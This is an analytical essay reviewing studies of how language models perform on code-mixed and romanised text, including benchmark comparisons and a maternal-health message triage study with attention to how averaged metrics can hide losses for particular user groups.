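In 2023, general-purpose language models handled mixed-language text poorly. In *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers* (2023), Zhang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested several of them on four tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, translating it, summarising it, and labelling the language of each word. Much smaller models trained for each task did better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model can process several languages without being able to handle a mixture of them.

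Specialised models may win for reasons that have nothing to do with mixing, so this comparison can't show how much harm the mixing did. Later studies use paired tests, which give a model the same questions in different written forms. Suppose a model scores $A_E$ on a set of questions in English, $A_L$ on the same questions in another language, and $A_M$ on a mixed version. The loss compared with English has two parts:

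$$A_E - A_M = (A_E - A_L) - (A_M - A_L)$$

The first bracket is the gap between English and the other language. The second is the model's gain when some of the words are changed to English. A study that measures only $A_E$ and $A_M$ can find a large loss even if mixing does no harm, because the model may be worse at the other language.

### English with foreign nouns, and the reverse

*Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured all three scores for English paired with Arabic, German, French and Chinese. It used three standard tests: Belebele, which asks questions about a short passage; MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects; and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It mixed languages in the passages and questions of Belebele, the questions of MMLU, and both sentences of each XNLI item.

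Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the mixed versions in two steps. It first rewrote each sentence with blanks in place of nouns, then filled each blank with a suitable word from a translation of the sentence. The method allows a switch only where the Equivalence Constraint and the Matrix Language Frame theory permit one. "What is the capital of this country?" might become "What is the capitale of this pays?" Mohamed and colleagues had also tried using software to match each noun with its translation before Claude made the swap. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rather than a bilingual reader, compare the two methods on 300 samples per language, and it chose the two-step version every time.

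They tested eight open models: three sizes of Meta's Llama, three of Qwen, Mistral's 7B model, and Allam 7B, which specialises in Arabic. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

Foreign nouns in English text lowered the average score of every model in every language. Llama 70B fell from 70% to 66% with Arabic or German nouns and to 67% with French or Chinese ones. Llama 8B fell from 59% to 48% with Arabic nouns. The results don't show larger drops for languages more distant from English, although Mohamed and colleagues had expected them. Averaged over the eight models, scores fell by 6.9 percentage points with Arabic nouns, 5.6 with German and 4.9 with Chinese.

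By contrast, inserting English nouns into text in the other languages usually raised scores. Scores rose in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, stayed the same in 7, and fell by a point in one. The largest gain was for Mistral 7B in Arabic, from 35% to 48%. Its original score was not far above chance, which is 25% on Belebele and MMLU and 33% on XNLI. Allam 7B, which was already good at Arabic, gained only one point.

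Averaging the published scores over the eight models puts the two experiments side by side.

| Other language | English only | English with foreign nouns | Other language with English nouns | Other language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 60.5% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 46.5% |
| German | 60.5% | 54.9% | 53.1% | 51.1% |
| French | 60.5% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| Chinese | 60.5% | 55.6% | 54.9% | 51.9% |

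The two mixed versions score within two points of each other in every row, so on average it matters little which language supplies the grammar. Most of the asymmetry comes from which single language the mixed version is compared with. A mixture of English and Arabic scores lower than English, where the models are strong, but higher than Arabic, where they are weak.

The largest models do show a smaller asymmetry that the starting point can't explain. Qwen 72B scored 69% in English and 68% in French, but only 65% in English with French nouns. If mixing did no harm, a model this good at both languages should have scored 68% or 69%. Llama 70B shows a similar pattern, with 70%, 68% and 67%. Both models scored 68% in French with English nouns, the same as in pure French. Inserting French nouns into English therefore seems to put these models one to four points below their scores in either language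 alone. The effect is small and might come from badly chosen French nouns in the test.

Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept both main conclusions in the version of *Lost in the Mix* published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They also kept their finding that extra training recovers part of the loss, while instructions in the prompt have inconsistent effects.

### Random words and four languages at once

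In a second experiment, Mohamed and colleagues replaced about 20% of the words in the English tests at random, ignoring grammar. Scores fell by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 5.6 for replacing nouns according to the rules, although the researchers had expected random replacement to do more harm. Random replacement gave the lower score in only 3 of the 32 combinations.

Mohamed and colleagues concluded that models have trouble with any disruption of an English sentence, grammatical or not. But the two conditions also differ in which words are replaced. One replaces nouns, which carry much of a question's meaning, while the other replaces randomly selected words, including words such as "the" and "of" that a reader can often do without. A fairer comparison would replace the same nouns in both conditions and break the grammar in only one.

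They then mixed several languages into the English questions of MMLU. Llama 70B's score fell from 77% to 72% with Arabic and Chinese nouns, and to 70% with either French and German nouns or all four languages. Six of the eight models did no worse with four languages than with whichever pair was harder for them. Arabic and Chinese, which bring in new scripts, didn't consistently lower scores more than French and German did. This suggests that changing scripts within a sentence is not a major problem in itself.

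### Factual questions in sixteen mixed versions

Winata and colleagues built a benchmark called CodeMixQA, which tests whether a model can recall an answer rather than recognise it among multiple choices. They took 1,000 short factual questions from an existing test, SimpleQA Verified, which is hard for models even in English, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rewrite them in mixtures of English and each of twelve other languages. Four of these languages, Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, appear in both their native scripts and Latin letters, which makes 16 variants in all.

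GPT-5.2 mixed the languages in each variant using four separate methods: replacing words at random, switching languages at points it selected as natural, keeping to English grammar, and keeping to the other language's grammar. This produced 64,000 questions. The results below are F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 100. The mixed-language scores are averages over all variants and methods.

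| Model | English | Mixed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.9 | 8.1 | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.0 | 11.4 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5 | 17.2 | 12% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.7 | 20.8 | 12% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 8.6 | 6.6 | 23% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.3 | 16.5 | 26% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.3 | 22.2 | 21% |
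| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 36.8 | 8% |

Winata and colleagues put the average drop at about 11% of the original score, which is only 2.3 points. Their table gives a relative drop of 12% or 13%, depending on how one averages it. Relative drops are also unstable when scores are this low. Qwen3 4B's score did not fall, but it answered so few questions correctly in English that its score had little room to fall.

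CodeMixQA has no version of the questions entirely in Hindi or Japanese. It measures $A_E$ and $A_M$ but not $A_L$, so its 11% figure combines any harm from mixing languages with the usual loss from using a language other than English.

Some of the drop may also come from questions whose meaning changed when they were rewritten. Native speakers rated a sample of the mixed questions from 1 to 5 for how accurately they preserved the original meaning. The versions in Toba Batak, a language spoken in Indonesia, were rated between 2.5 and 2.7, and GPT-4.1 had its lowest score on them, at 33.6. The Spanish, French and Indonesian versions were all rated at least 4.85, and GPT-4.1 scored between 37.9 and 38.5 on them, about two points below its English result. Two points is probably a better estimate of how much mixing languages lowers this model's score when the questions are well formed and the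 language is widely used.

Models scored highest on the kind of mixing that people found least natural. Native speakers rated questions with English grammar 2.99 out of 5 for naturalness and those with the other language's grammar 3.88, while the models' average scores were 14.9 and 14.4. The difference in model scores is small, and three of the eleven models scored higher with the other language's grammar. GPT-OSS 120B had a larger gap, scoring 24.1 with English grammar and 21.1 with the other language's. A developer who tested this model only on sentences with English grammar would overestimate how well it answers questions written the way bilingual people prefer.

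Script had a large effect on some models but no consistent effect across them. GPT-OSS 20B scored 19.2 on Marathi-English questions in Devanagari and 11.7 on the same questions in Latin letters, while GPT-4.1 scored 35.7 and 35.1. Averaging scores over models or testing in only one script would hide this variation.

### Is it the mixing or the language?

*Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison missing from CodeMixQA. Its benchmark has 2,619 factual questions in English, in 11 Indian languages, and in a mixture of English with each. The mixed questions keep the Indian language's grammar and script but use English content words in Latin letters. GPT-5.3 wrote these mixed questions, and native speakers checked the sentence templates.

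Across nine open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy in the Indian languages was up to 50 points lower than in English. Accuracy on the mixed questions was, on average, within about 5 points of English. Mixing therefore removed most of the loss seen in the Indian languages, but a study that compared mixed questions only with English would have recorded mixing as a small loss.

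Mazumder and colleagues also converted whole questions into Latin letters without adding English words. This helped only a little, and the mixed versions did 10 to 20% better. In one example, a model couldn't name the official language of the Kingdom of Sicily when asked in Hindi, in either script, but it answered correctly after rewriting the question as "Sicily ka samrajya ki official language kya hai?" This version contains the usual English spelling of "Sicily", which fits with Gopal and colleagues' finding that familiar spellings of names matter more than Latin letters as such.

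Accuracy on these questions probably overstates how well models handle mixed input in general. Each question asks for a single fact about a named thing, so the name and the property carry nearly all the meaning, and both are in English. A model has much less English to rely on when a customer explains in Hindi why a refund is late and "refund" is the only English word.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) has results that suggest the opposite. It reports how often three models gave faithful answers, meaning answers without invented content.

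| Model | English | Hindi | Hindi-English mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

Here the mixed questions were about as hard as pure Hindi, and the English words gave almost no help. The two studies may differ in which words were in English, in script, or in how they marked the answers. In both, the gap between English and the Indian language is far larger than any additional harm from mixing. A model's score in plain Hindi therefore gives operators a useful warning about how it will handle Hindi mixed with English, although it may understate performance when the important words are in English.

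### Whether larger models cope better

Foreign nouns in English text lowered Llama 70B's score by an average of 3.5 points and Llama 8B's by 8.5, which suggests that larger models are less affected. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *MUBENCH*.

The researchers translated a dozen English tests into 61 languages with GPT-4o. To make the mixed versions, they replaced parts of each English item (its instructions, question and answer choices) with translations, giving each part a 50% chance of replacement. The question might be in Swahili and the answer choices in Korean, but languages were seldom mixed within a sentence. Most items contained up to three languages, and those in one test of factual knowledge contained up to nine.

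Han and colleagues compared each model's score on mixed-language items with its average score across the individual languages. Small models often did better on the mixed items, because parts of those items were still in English. As models grew, their scores in individual languages improved more than their scores on mixed items. Qwen models were more stable than Google's Gemma models.

The baseline may explain part of this. An item that keeps about half its parts in English contains far more English than the average over 61 languages. The extra English helps a small model that is poor at most of those languages much more than a large model that already knows them. The large model's mixed score will therefore look worse against its average even if it is no worse at mixing. The findings of Han and colleagues and of Mohamed and colleagues are compatible, because larger models lose less compared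 with English and also have less to gain from the English in a mixed message.

Neither result is strong evidence of how well a model would answer a customer in India, where people usually write support messages in two languages and switch between them within a sentence. A question in Swahili with answers in Korean is a reasonable test of whether a model can connect its languages, but few people would ever type one.

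### When mixed input beats a single language

Models sometimes score higher on mixed input than on English, which suggests that mixing languages doesn't always make a question harder. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues found several such cases in *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, presented in August 2026. They generated pairs of sentences from templates built on "all", "some" and "no", and gave the models the same task as XNLI. They machine-translated the sentences into Arabic, German, French, Hindi and Swahili. In the mixed condition, the two sentences in a pair were in different languages.

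Each combination of languages had 1,000 pairs, divided equally among the three answers, so a model that guessed would score 33.3%. Most of the six models scored close to that. Llama 3 8B stayed between 29% and 33% on every mixed combination. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone can move a score by about three points in either direction, so most of these differences are too small to be meaningful.

Gemma 7B's results seem to be the best evidence that mixing languages helps, but they may not reflect better reasoning. The model scored 17% when both sentences were in English and 43% when the first was in Hindi and the second in German. Guessing would get about a third right, so in English Gemma must have been systematically choosing wrong labels or giving answers that the marking program couldn't read. Changing the languages could have raised the score just by disrupting that pattern. Abdaljalil and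 colleagues give a similar warning, and add that translation may have simplified some sentences or altered a word that decides the answer, such as "all" or "not".

Only Fanar 9B did clearly better than guessing across languages. It scored 65% with both sentences in English and 67% with a German sentence followed by a French one, a difference that could be due to chance. Its scores on other mixed-language pairs were mostly lower, and several were below 45%. These results therefore provide no evidence that mixing languages helps in general.

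### Why accuracy falls

Mohamed and colleagues favour the explanation that foreign words disrupt sentence structure. The results for the largest models support this slightly, since Qwen 72B did worse on English with French nouns than on either language alone. But English nouns did no harm in French sentences, even though they also interrupt the structure. Random replacement, which breaks the grammar, did no more damage than careful replacement. If disrupted structure matters, it seems to account for only a few points.

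Weak knowledge of the other language explains much more. It predicts that English words should help most where a model is weakest, as they did for Mistral 7B and Allam 7B in Arabic. It also predicts the large gaps between English and the Indian languages that Mazumder and colleagues found. If a model fails on mixed messages because its Hindi is weak, training it on Hindi will help more than training it on switching between languages.

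Another possibility is that models have to translate the question into English before they can reason about it. Winata and colleagues found that the models that write out their reasoning consistently did so in English, even when most of the question was in another language. They then had GPT-OSS 120B look for errors in Qwen3 30B's reasoning traces. It found more errors when the question was mixed than when it was in English, most often unsupported claims, unjustified leaps and ambiguous facts. If a model misreads one Hindi word at the start, it may reason correctly from there but answer the wrong question.

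This evidence is suggestive but weak. GPT-OSS 120B lost 21% of its own score on mixed questions, so it may have misread some questions when judging the reasoning about them. Models might well make more errors on pure Hindi too, which Winata and colleagues didn't test. Models also don't have to reason in English. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) presents a framework for analysing and teaching reasoning that switches between languages.

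### The problem of synthetic test text

All these explanations assume that the tests resemble what people write, but most of the tests come from language models or templates. In *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) tested how sensitive people are to small departures from natural mixing. They collected sentences that bilingual people had written or said, up to 1,000 for each of 11 language pairs, and made a minimally altered version of each sentence. Bilingual readers consistently preferred the originals in all 11 language pairs.

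Unnatural text could bias the results in either direction. It may make a test too hard, by using combinations of words that neither people nor models have seen, or by changing what a question means. It may also make a test too easy, as with Winata and colleagues' questions with English grammar, or questions in which every important word is English. So one can't correct for the bias by assuming that real users will get better results than the benchmark suggests.

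Researchers' choice of words to replace also limits what the tests cover. Mohamed and colleagues replaced nouns, which are the easiest words to swap. Real writers also switch verbs, whole clauses and word endings, and they spell the same word in several ways. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that more complex switching may cause larger losses. A set of real messages with agreed answers would resolve much of this uncertainty, but such messages are harder to collect and to pair with English versions. Someone would have to translate a real Hindi-English message into English, and the English version would then be the synthetic one.

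### Models released in 2026

*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on English mixed with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, all in Latin letters. It took 100 items from each of seven tasks, including arithmetic problems, sentiment analysis and word analogies, and replaced increasing amounts of the English to make three levels of mixing. Its English baseline has the same limitation as CodeMixQA's.

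| Model | English | Lightest mixing | Heaviest mixing | Loss at heaviest mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3% | 46.1% | 44.3% | 8.0 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 7.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 7.5 points |

GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, and the other two models from 2026. The newer models answered mixed questions much more accurately, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on the most heavily mixed questions than GPT-3.5 Turbo did in English. But the gap between English and mixed input hardly changed in points. As a share of the English score, it fell from 15% to 11 or 12%.

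Most of the loss appears at the lightest level of mixing. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.3 points there and only 2.2 more as the mixing increased. If the amount of mixing were the main cause, the loss should grow more steadily. Something common to all three levels, such as the conversion to Latin letters or errors in the automatic rewriting, may account for part of it. The published examples contain some obvious errors, such as the non-word "jharibharghghaghghudhiya" in a Tamil one.

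Das and colleagues found that scores fell as mixing increased, whereas Winata and colleagues reported higher scores on more densely mixed questions. In both studies, models probably did better when the question stayed closer to English. Das and colleagues increased the mixing by removing English words. Winata and colleagues measured mixing with an index that also counts switches between languages, and it was usually highest for questions that followed English grammar.

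The results table in *Indi-RomCoM* gives other reasons for caution. It has identical rows for Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, so at least two of the three are almost certainly wrong. Two Qwen3 models scored higher on mixed questions than on English ones, and the larger scored only 29.5% in English, less than the smaller. Problems with answer format could explain this better than skill with mixed language. The rows for the 2026 models show no such signs, but they may still contain errors because they come from the same table.

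A second study from 2026 suggests that a better general model doesn't automatically overcome the problem. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tested whether models can tell satire from factual statements in code-switched text. Even the best model tested, Gemma 4 31B, improved a good deal when trained on mixed examples. Asking models to reason step by step helped some weaker ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 44.8 to 47.9, but it lowered Gemma 4 31B's score on mixed sentences by 1.6 points. Most errors were factual sentences labelled as satire, and in their reasoning traces, models often treated everyday colloquial expressions as signs of a joke. A model can understand every word of a mixed message and still misjudge it because it treats ordinary informal style as evidence of what the writer means.

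The gap has therefore narrowed somewhat in relative terms, but on the available evidence it has not closed. Stronger models released since these tests may do better. None of these studies tests a leading 2026 model on the same questions in English, Hindi and a natural mixture of the two. That comparison is needed to show how much of the remaining gap comes from mixing.

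## Romanised messages in a maternal health service

The *Script Gap* study tested whether language models could triage messages (sort them by urgency) as reliably in Latin letters as in native script. It used messages that pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers had sent to a maternal health organisation over WhatsApp, rather than synthetic questions like those in other benchmarks. The models were generally less reliable on messages in Latin letters, and the organisation would have had trouble noticing the errors because a mislabelled message looks like any other in the logs.

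### The messages and the labels

The main set has 3,153 messages in English, Hindi, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi, Telugu and Nepali. The study's counts of right and wrong labels imply that 1,774 were romanised and 1,058 were in native script, which leaves about 320 in English.

Eight models gave each message one of three labels. "Emergency" covers symptoms that might need immediate care, such as bleeding. "Non-emergency" covers routine matters such as diet or vaccination dates, and "insufficient information" covers messages too vague to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek did best. All five date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models.

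The main measure is a weighted F1 score. Each label $k$ gets its own score, and the average counts each label in proportion to how many messages it truly applies to:

$$F_1^{(k)} = \frac{2 P_k R_k}{P_k + R_k}, \qquad F_1 = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_1^{(k)}$$

Here $P_k$ (precision) is the share of messages given label $k$ that belong under it, $R_k$ (recall) is the share of messages belonging under label $k$ that were given it, and $n_k$ is the number of messages that belong under it, out of $n$ in total. Because rare labels have little weight, a model can do badly on one and still get a good score.

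Different people wrote the romanised and the native-script messages, so a difference in scores could come from what they asked. The researchers therefore added a paired test called the parallel set, which is based on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations.

### A gap in every language

The first version of the study gives scores by language for the five best models. Subtracting the romanised score from the native-script score gives the loss in points.

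| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Punjabi | 4.1 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| Nepali | 9.5 | 11.5 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Telugu | 11.4 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 12.9 |
| Marathi | 17.2 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 26.0 | 16.4 |
| Kannada | 18.3 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 26.4 | 23.8 |

Models scored higher on native script than on romanised text in all 30 comparisons. Latin letters alone can't be the cause, since the same models scored between 76.5 and 82.4 on English messages. Romanisation lowered every model's score least on Hindi. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) note in *The Invisible Gap* that public text collections contain more romanised Hindi than any other romanised Indian language, so models have probably been trained on more of it. A company that tested only Hindi would get a misleadingly good result.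 Claude lost over five times as many points on Marathi as on Hindi, although the two languages use the same native script.

The figures for individual languages are not very stable. In a revised version of the study, the reported gap reaches 24 points, less than the largest gaps in the table, and two of the models have new scores. GPT-4o's loss on Marathi shrank from 16.1 points to 3.7, while Qwen3's loss on Kannada fell only from 26.4 to 22.3. Romanised messages still scored lower in all 12 revised comparisons.

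The average loss was 5.4 points on the parallel set, where only the written form varies, and about 8.6 points on the real messages. Part of this difference may come from content, since people who type in Latin letters may ask shorter or vaguer questions. Or the real romanised messages may have messier spelling than the parallel ones. Converting the real messages back to native script recovered most of the loss, so spelling probably accounts for much of it.

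Romanised messages that mixed languages, mostly with English, scored 80.3 on average, and those that didn't scored 70.4. This fits Mazumder and colleagues' earlier finding that English content words make Indian-language questions easier for models. But the comparison isn't paired, and Hindi speakers may be both more likely to mix in English and easier for the models to understand.

Romanised messages were also more likely to get a different label if the organisation switched models. The five best models all agreed on the label for 52.2% of romanised messages, compared with 60.4% of native-script messages and 63.9% of English ones.

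### Which mistakes the models made

The clearest change was in non-emergency messages. Models labelled 12.8% of them "insufficient information" in native script and 25.2% when romanised. In the first version of the study, which averaged the five best models, the rates were lower but also nearly doubled, from 7.0% to 13.5%.

Recall of emergencies barely changed, from 66.8% in native script to 65.4% in romanised text. Models also labelled fewer of the romanised emergencies as non-emergencies, the most dangerous mistake, so they must have labelled more of them "insufficient information". The first version reports a small rise in missed emergencies, from 6.5% to 7.7%, but it must define a miss more narrowly, because a recall of 66.8% means that models failed to flag a third of emergencies even in native script. For a service deciding whether to use such a model at all, that failure rate matters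 more than the difference between scripts.

The stable average hides large differences between languages. The revised version gives the recall of emergencies separately for two models.

| Language | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3, native | Qwen3, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 75.4% | 70.1% | 78.5% | 64.9% |
| Punjabi | 80.0% | 67.2% | 81.1% | 67.2% |
| Nepali | 74.5% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 70.7% |
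| Telugu | 64.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Marathi | 38.6% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 54.8% |
| Kannada | 50.0% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 62.7% |

Both models found 13 or 14 percentage points fewer of the romanised emergencies in Punjabi, but 11 to 14 points more in Marathi. The published Punjabi percentages all fit a total of 67 romanised emergencies, so 13 points is only about nine messages, and chance may explain some of these differences. Even so, an operator could not conclude from steady overall recall that Punjabi speakers were safe.

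How much an "insufficient information" result harms the sender depends on what the service does next. It might ask her for more details or pass the message to a member of staff. Either way, a woman who wanted to know when her baby's next vaccine is due gets her answer later, and she may not write again. The extra step could still catch an emergency, but only after a delay. Most of the extra harm would therefore come from help that arrives late or never, though the romanised messages also produced some false alarms, which take up clinicians' time and can send people to hospital unnecessarily.

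### Understanding a message and acting on it

"Tika kb lgega isko" means "When will this one get the vaccine?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified this as a question about vaccination timing, then noted that it mentioned no symptoms and chose "insufficient information". Another parent asked in Devanagari when children should be vaccinated. Claude again noted that there were no symptoms but chose "non-emergency", which was the correct label for both messages.

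The researchers argue that this is typical, and that models usually understand romanised messages but don't act correctly on what they have understood. To test this, they used a second language model to check whether the first model's written reasoning captured the main medical content of the original message, regardless of whether the final label was right. They then kept only the pairs from the parallel set in which the first model had understood both written forms.

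In one of these questions, a person who had colon surgery three days earlier reports stomach pain and a fever. The correct label in this set is "emergent". Given the romanised Hindi version, the model identified the surgery, pain and fever as red flags. But it assigned the less urgent label "conditionally emergent", citing a lack of detail in the message.

Across the 1,527 pairs that remained, the weighted F1 score was 74.8 in native script and 70.9 in Latin letters, a gap of 3.8 points before rounding. The gap on the full parallel set was 5.4 points, so about 70% of the loss seems to occur after the model has correctly interpreted the message.

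The results by language are less tidy.

| Language | Pairs kept | Native | Romanised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjabi | 324 | 72.3 | 73.1 | +0.8 |
| Telugu | 174 | 73.7 | 72.7 | −1.0 |
| Hindi | 364 | 76.5 | 74.5 | −2.0 |
| Nepali | 257 | 75.7 | 71.0 | −4.7 |
| Marathi | 263 | 72.6 | 63.7 | −8.9 |
| Kannada | 145 | 79.1 | 67.9 | −11.2 |

The English part of the comparison has 397 questions. If each language started with about that many, the model correctly interpreted both versions of over 90% of the questions in Hindi, but of fewer than half in Telugu and Kannada. Misinterpretation is therefore still a big problem in those two languages, and the aggregate understates it because it excludes the pairs that the model misinterpreted. Among the Telugu questions that the model interpreted correctly, hardly any gap remained.

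The judging model was also fairly lenient. Its instructions allowed missing or slightly distorted details if the overall clinical picture was right, but losing a detail such as "since yesterday" might be enough to change a label. On a sample of 20 romanised messages per language, it agreed with human judges 95% of the time in Hindi but only 75% in Nepali. A model's written reasoning also need not reflect how it arrived at the label. There is good evidence that models often understand romanised messages and still mislabel them, but the 70% figure is much less certain.

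Other parts of the data show that Claude also simply misunderstood some messages. When it labelled real romanised messages wrongly, its explanations contained "appears regional", apparently a comment on the language, 37 times and "without translation" 17 times. When its labels were correct, the first phrase appeared once and the second never did.

The researchers think a model can understand a routine question and still ask for more information because irregular spelling narrows the margin between "non-emergency" and "insufficient information", so that a small disturbance tips the decision. The wording of the prompts may be a simpler explanation, since the published versions define "insufficient information" as including "vague, incomplete, or poorly written messages". A model that followed this literally could choose that label because of abbreviations like "kb" for "kab" ("when"), even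 if it knew what they meant. But one of the longer prompts also told models not to penalise informal or ungrammatical messages, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. Rerunning the test without the words "poorly written" would show how much they matter.

The researchers also measured how uncertain models are about the text itself. At each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how widely they are spread:

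$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log_2 p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If the model is sure what comes next, $H$ is close to 0. Two models that hadn't been among the five best had a higher average entropy on romanised text than on native script: 5.6 bits compared with 3.6 for GPT-OSS 20B, and 4.6 compared with 1.7 for Qwen2.5 14B.

The entropy results are weaker evidence for the paper's explanation than they appear. Both models also had higher entropy on English (4.9 and 3.7 bits) than on native script, yet English messages were among the easiest to triage. Tokenisers cut native script into small fragments that are easy to predict, which partly explains its low entropy per token. Comparing entropy per message or per character would be more informative.

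### The estimate of two million errors

*Script Gap* estimates that romanisation could cause nearly 2 million excess triage errors at the partner organisation. The calculation multiplies the number of people the organisation reaches by the share who romanise and by the average loss:

$$41{,}000{,}000 \times 0.56 \times 0.086 \approx 1{,}970{,}000$$

In the study's sample, 56% of messages were romanised (1,774 of 3,153). But the researchers stratified the sample, so its mix of languages and scripts may not match the organisation's traffic. If most of the organisation's users write in Hindi, which they romanise 83% of the time, the true share is probably well above 56%.

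The 8.6% is a difference in F1 scores, which isn't quite the same as a difference in error rates. The study's counts give the error rates directly. GPT-4o mislabelled 575 of the 1,774 romanised messages (32.4%) and 272 of the 1,058 in native script (25.7%). That difference of 6.7 points would give about 1.5 million excess errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mislabelled 28.9% and 20.9%, and that difference would give about 1.8 million. The parallel set removes differences in what people ask, and its 5.4-point gap would give 1.2 million.

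A larger problem is that the calculation assumes each of the 41 million people sends exactly one message and that a model triages it. Many may never write to the organisation, and others may write every week. The study tested the models on messages the organisation had already collected, and none of the labels affected a patient's care. The result is best read as a rate. If a model like these triaged 41 million messages, 56% of them romanised, it would make roughly 1 to 2 million more errors than if everyone had used native script. Many of these errors would be routine questions labelled "insufficient information" rather than missed emergencies.

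### How an average hides a group's loss

An operator's overall score is the average of the scores $a_g$ of each group of users, weighted by the share $s_g$ of messages that each group sends:

$$A = \sum_g s_g\, a_g$$

Suppose that 90% of messages score 80 and the other 10% score 70. The average is $0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 70 = 79$, so the operator sees a difference of one point even though one group gets answers that are ten points worse.

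Even that point may go undetected. If staff check a random 1,000 messages a month for errors, chance alone will typically move a score near 80 by about 1.3 points. Splitting the same 1,000 messages by written form would help, since a ten-point gap between 100 romanised messages and 900 others is about twice the typical chance variation in that gap. But the operator must have recorded which messages were romanised, and with only 100 of them, staff could easily miss a smaller gap.

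An update can also lower quality for one group while raising the average. If a new model gains two points on the 90% and loses ten on the 10%, the average rises by 0.8 points. More often, quality doesn't change, and if the service has handled romanised messages badly since its first day, a chart of quality over time will be flat.

Romanised messages make up 56% of the *Script Gap* sample, so a loss of 8.6 points on them would lower the average by nearly five points. The organisation could still overlook this loss if it had no separate score for native-script messages to compare with, or if it had chosen the model based on its results in English.

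Gumma and colleagues studied questions sent to an Indian eye hospital's chatbot. 11% of the questions were not labelled as English, which is close to the 10% group in the example. When they tested 24 models on the questions in 2024, answers to the Indian-language questions were generally less factually correct than answers to the English ones. If the English answers are good, this gap barely lowers the overall score, because it affects only about a ninth of the questions.

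Obrocka and colleagues tested a language-labelling tool on 400 random questions from South Africa's MomConnect helpdesk, and it labelled 77.5% of them correctly. Labelling every question as English would have been correct for 76.5%, but would have mislabelled every question in isiZulu or isiXhosa.

A measure can also fail within a group. Sharma and colleagues asked four models to rewrite 142 English answers in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, and scored the results with software that compares the meaning of two texts. One model, Qwen3.5-35B, sometimes returned the English text unchanged instead of writing Telugu. These copies scored a perfect 1.000 because they matched the original exactly, while the answers it did write in Telugu averaged 0.67. More copies would therefore raise the model's average score, misleading an operator who relied on it to judge quality.

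A model's score also depends on how an operator treats failed outputs. Of the 142 Telugu answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25 were invalid, nearly all because they contained Telugu script. Counting them as zero gave the model an average of 0.630. By the published counts, leaving them out would raise the average to about 0.76, though Sharma and colleagues put it at 0.82. Either figure would make the model look close to GPT-5.5, which scored 0.794 and had no invalid Telugu answers.

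Better models reduce these obvious failures, but automatic scores may still not reflect differences that readers notice. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026, were 0.004 apart on the automatic measure. Native speakers gave GPT-5.5 an average of 10.73 out of 12 and Claude 9.30, mainly because GPT-5.5's language was more natural. The two scales have different units, so the 357-fold underestimate that Sharma and colleagues describe has no clear meaning. The human scores come from only 72 answers, which were chosen to include likely failures, with one rater for each language.

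### Other people who write this way

Services elsewhere have similar users, although few studies compare written forms as directly. *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) used 3,719 messages from two WhatsApp groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi. The members wrote in English, Swahili and Sheng, an urban slang that blends Swahili, English and other local languages. The researchers had seven models judge whether each message was positive, negative or neutral, hoping to alert the groups' medical facilitator to unhappy members.

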